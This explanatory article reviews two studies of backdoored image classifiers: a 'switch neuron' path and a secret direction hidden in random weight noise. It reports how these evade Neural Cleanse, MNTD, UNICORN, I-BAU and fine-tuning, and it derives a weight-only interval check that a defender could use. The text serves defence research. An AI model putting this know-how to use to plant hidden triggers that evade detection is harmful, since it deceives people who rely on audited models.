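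### What Cao and colleagues proved

Cao and colleagues compare the backdoored model with a pruned copy, which lacks the neurons of the backdoor path and is therefore clean. They prove three results:

- A defence that uses only the model's outputs reaches the same verdict on both models.
- So does a defence that uses only the slopes of the outputs with respect to the input.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on clean data, leaves the parameters of the path unchanged.

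All three assume that no input the defence uses activates the path. This includes the patterns the defence constructs during its search, so checking only the clean images it starts from isn't enough.

The fine-tuning proof also assumes that training changes weights only to reduce classification errors. Many training recipes add weight decay, which slightly shrinks every weight at each step, even those that have no effect on the errors. In the 3 by 3 example, the trigger contributes 2.4 to the neuron's total and the bias subtracts 2.3. If decay shrinks the weights by 4.2% and leaves the bias alone, the two cancel out, so even the exact trigger no longer activates the neuron. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, this would take about 8,500 steps, or 18 passes through the MNIST training images in batches of 128. If the bias shrinks at the same rate, the backdoor still works, with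 a slightly weaker signal.

### The tests on the switch neuron

Cao and colleagues also tested several defences. MNTD trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their outputs on a fixed set of inputs. I-BAU alternates between searching for a trigger that causes errors and retraining the model to resist it.

| Defence | Dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Flagged 0 of 5 backdoored models in each setting |
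| MNTD | MNIST (two architectures), CIFAR-10 | Flagged 0 of 5 in each setting |
| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | Attack success 100% |
| I-BAU | MNIST, fully connected | Attack success 100%, clean accuracy from 95.51% to 95.58% |
| I-BAU | MNIST, convolutional | Attack success 100%, clean accuracy from 99.01% to 93.05% |
| I-BAU | CIFAR-10 | Attack success 10%, clean accuracy from 80.15% to 18.59% |

On MNIST, the attack success rate also stayed high during 50 rounds of fine-tuning on the whole training set. Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 lowered the success rate of Hong and colleagues' backdoor to 88%.

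The detection tests are small. If a detector flags none of five models, its true detection rate could plausibly be as high as 45%. The proofs are stronger evidence because they explain why Neural Cleanse and MNTD should do no better on these models than on clean ones.

I-BAU's result on CIFAR-10 is hardly a successful removal. With ten classes, random guessing would give the target label and the correct label 10% of the time each, so the defence had destroyed most of what the model had learned. Cao and colleagues tried other settings for I-BAU and got the same outcome.

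### Pruning silent neurons

The backdoor path is inactive on clean images, which makes gradient searches fail but can also help a defender find it. If a neuron outputs zero on all of a defender's clean images, the defender can delete it without changing any prediction on those images. The main risk is deleting a neuron that responds to rare but legitimate inputs.

Fine-pruning uses this idea by removing neurons with low activations on clean data, then fine-tuning the model. Lipschitz pruning needs no data and removes neurons whose output can change unusually fast, which would include the strong amplifiers later in the path. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that both can weaken their original attack, but versions they altered to withstand pruning kept a high success rate on MNIST.

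They also considered a defence that deletes every first-layer neuron that is silent on clean data. This can remove the path their proofs need, which must be silent on the defender's data. A version of the attack altered to survive the defence still succeeded 100% of the time on a CIFAR-10 model, but the proofs do not cover that version.

### A check that uses the valid range

A defender can also use the valid range to check the model without data or gradients. This check is derived below from the switch neuron's formula, without experimental results.

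Interval arithmetic uses the limits of a sum's terms to calculate the lowest and highest values the sum can reach. For a first-layer neuron, the highest total is the ceiling from the one-line formula plus the bias. Swapping the upper and lower limits in the formula gives the lowest total. The table compares the 3 by 3 filter when its bias is zero and when it is a switch neuron with λ = 0.1.

| | Ordinary filter | Switch neuron |
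|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | −2.3 |
| Lowest total | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Highest total | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of the interval above zero | 65% | 2.7% |

The highest total a switch neuron can reach is always λ, however large its weights are. Here, valid inputs can move the total over a range of 3.7, but the output can never exceed 0.1. Multiplying the weights and bias by the same factor doesn't change the share of that range above zero, so an attacker can't hide this sign of a backdoor by rescaling the neuron.

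A neuron whose highest total is zero or less is harmless, because no valid input activates it. The suspicious neurons are those whose highest total is just above zero. Training without a backdoor may also produce some of these, and only measurements on clean models could show how many.

A defender can test each suspect filter. The trigger is the input that gives the filter its highest total, so the defender can calculate it with the attacker's one-line formula. It covers the positions where the filter's weights are non-zero. If stamping this pattern on a few images gives them all the same label, the model probably has a backdoor. The first layer of a ResNet-18 has only 64 filters, so a defender could skip the interval calculation and try all 64 patterns.

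Another sign of the backdoor is how much the rest of the path amplifies the switch's output. With Cao and colleagues' default settings, an output of 0.1 grows until it adds 100 to the target class's score and subtracts 100 from every other score. Interval arithmetic gives these figures exactly because each later neuron in the path has only one input. In ordinary deep layers, interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between neurons, so its bounds quickly become too wide to be useful.

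The defender has to express the limits in the units the model uses. If batch normalisation follows the first layer, the defender must also fold its multiplier and constant into that layer's weights and bias before doing the calculation.

An attacker could raise the share above zero by increasing λ, but the switch would then respond to more inputs by accident. For 16 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, raising λ from 0.5 to 4 increases the share from 3% to 25%.

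This sign depends on the switch neuron being silent for almost every valid input, so altered versions of the attack may not show it. Backdoors made by data poisoning usually have no single switch neuron. Among the defences Cao and colleagues tested, Lipschitz pruning is the closest to the interval check. Both use only the weights, but Lipschitz pruning measures how steeply a neuron's output can rise, while the interval check measures how high it can go.

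### A backdoor hidden in random noise

Cao and colleagues' proofs cover particular types of defence, whereas Choudhary and colleagues want a guarantee against every efficient algorithm that can read the model's weights, including those not yet invented. Earlier proofs of this kind either covered only single-layer networks with random weights or relied on indistinguishability obfuscation, a still impractical cryptographic method of scrambling programs.

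The attack changes selected columns of weights in the fully connected layers. It adds to each column a random multiple of a secret sparse direction, which carries the backdoor signal. It also adds random noise to every weight in the column to hide that direction.

To prove that detection is hard, Choudhary and colleagues need a clean model for comparison, so they use the original model with the noise but without the secret direction. To show that this reference model is clean, they assume that the original model's top score usually exceeds the next one by a certain margin. If the scores are 7 and 4, for instance, the margin is 3, and the label can't change as long as the noise moves each score by less than 1.5. With weak enough noise, the reference model therefore gives nearly all inputs the same labels as the original. In tests, the two agreed on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

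A detector has to tell apart two sets of weights that differ only in the secret direction. This is equivalent to Sparse PCA detection, a known statistical problem. The solver receives random lists of d numbers and must decide whether they vary equally in all directions or more in one hidden direction that involves only k of the d positions.

The proof shows that any good backdoor detector could be used to solve the Sparse PCA problem. An algorithm can rescale the lists, add them to the original weights and run the detector on the resulting model. This model is exactly a backdoored model if the lists have a hidden direction and exactly a clean reference model otherwise, so the detector's output shows whether the direction exists. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the extra variation is weak enough, so no efficient detector should exist either.

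### How far the proof applies to the tested models

The guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it describes layers that grow without limit. It requires the ratio of hidden variance to noise variance to be small compared with k√(log d/n), where n is the number of altered columns. For the layers Choudhary and colleagues tested, this expression is about 15 to 17, but the ratios they used were between about 4,000 and 26,000. They argue that the ratio grows no faster than k from one architecture to another. That is compatible with the theorem for very large layers but gives no guarantee at the sizes they tested.

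With these ratios, the hidden change to a column in the ResNet-18 models is typically four to seven times as long as the noise that should conceal it. If the attacker had edited a public model, a defender could subtract the original weights and see that most of the changes lay along nearly the same line. The proof is supposed to rule out such detection even when the defender knows the original weights.

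A defender who knew what clean accuracy to expect could also identify many of the backdoored models with an ordinary test set. On SVHN, the ResNet-18 reference models averaged 94.3% and the backdoored ones 85.2%. This check wouldn't work for the vision transformers on CIFAR-10, where the difference was only 0.2 points.

Choudhary and colleagues tested three detectors on ten backdoored and ten clean reference models in each of nine settings. One of the detectors, UNICORN, searches for triggers in pixels and internal features together. A detector's advantage is the absolute difference between the shares of backdoored and clean models it flags, so an advantage of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

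| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Clean reference models flagged | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 | 0.14 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 | 0.01 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 | 0.21 |

The overall mean advantage is 0.12. The calculation ignores the sign of the advantage in each setting, so even random guessing would average above zero. A detector that flagged a third of all models at random would score about 0.17 with groups of ten, so Neural Cleanse did no better than chance. UNICORN flagged nearly twice as many backdoored models as clean ones, which suggests that it detected some sign of the backdoors.

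FeatureRE classified every model the same way in eight of the nine settings, whether or not the model had a backdoor. Its thresholds may not have suited these networks. Running it with the same configuration on an ordinary patch backdoor would show whether it was working properly.

### Removal without detection

Choudhary and colleagues also fine-tuned the fully connected layers of the backdoored models on a few hundred clean images. The table gives attack success rates before and after 20 passes through these images.

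| Dataset | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | ViT-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% to over 99% | 93.5% to 40.3% | 99.6% to over 99% |
| SVHN | 75.5% to 71.1% | 80.4% to 3.1% | 95.5% to 63.6% |
| GTSRB | 75.0% to 4.9% | 60.8% to 21.9% | 70.8% to 56.2% |

Fine-tuning had more effect here than on the switch neuron, probably because these altered weights also cause errors on clean images, which training can correct. But clean accuracy doesn't reliably show whether the backdoor is gone. For the ConvNet on CIFAR-10, a single pass of fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%, but the attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

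Choudhary and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them, because any detector that flags their backdoored models must also flag the clean reference models, which would mean rejecting harmless ones. However, a platform would reject few harmless models if it could recognise added noise and honest developers rarely published models containing it. The argument is also weaker at the tested strengths, where the proof doesn't guarantee that detection fails.

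*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) covers the theory of removing backdoors without first detecting them. A defender using this approach would apply it to every model that might have a backdoor, so it must do little harm to clean models. PatchCleanser already works this way for small patches, by covering parts of each input, but its guarantee doesn't extend to Choudhary and colleagues' trigger, which is spread over the whole image.
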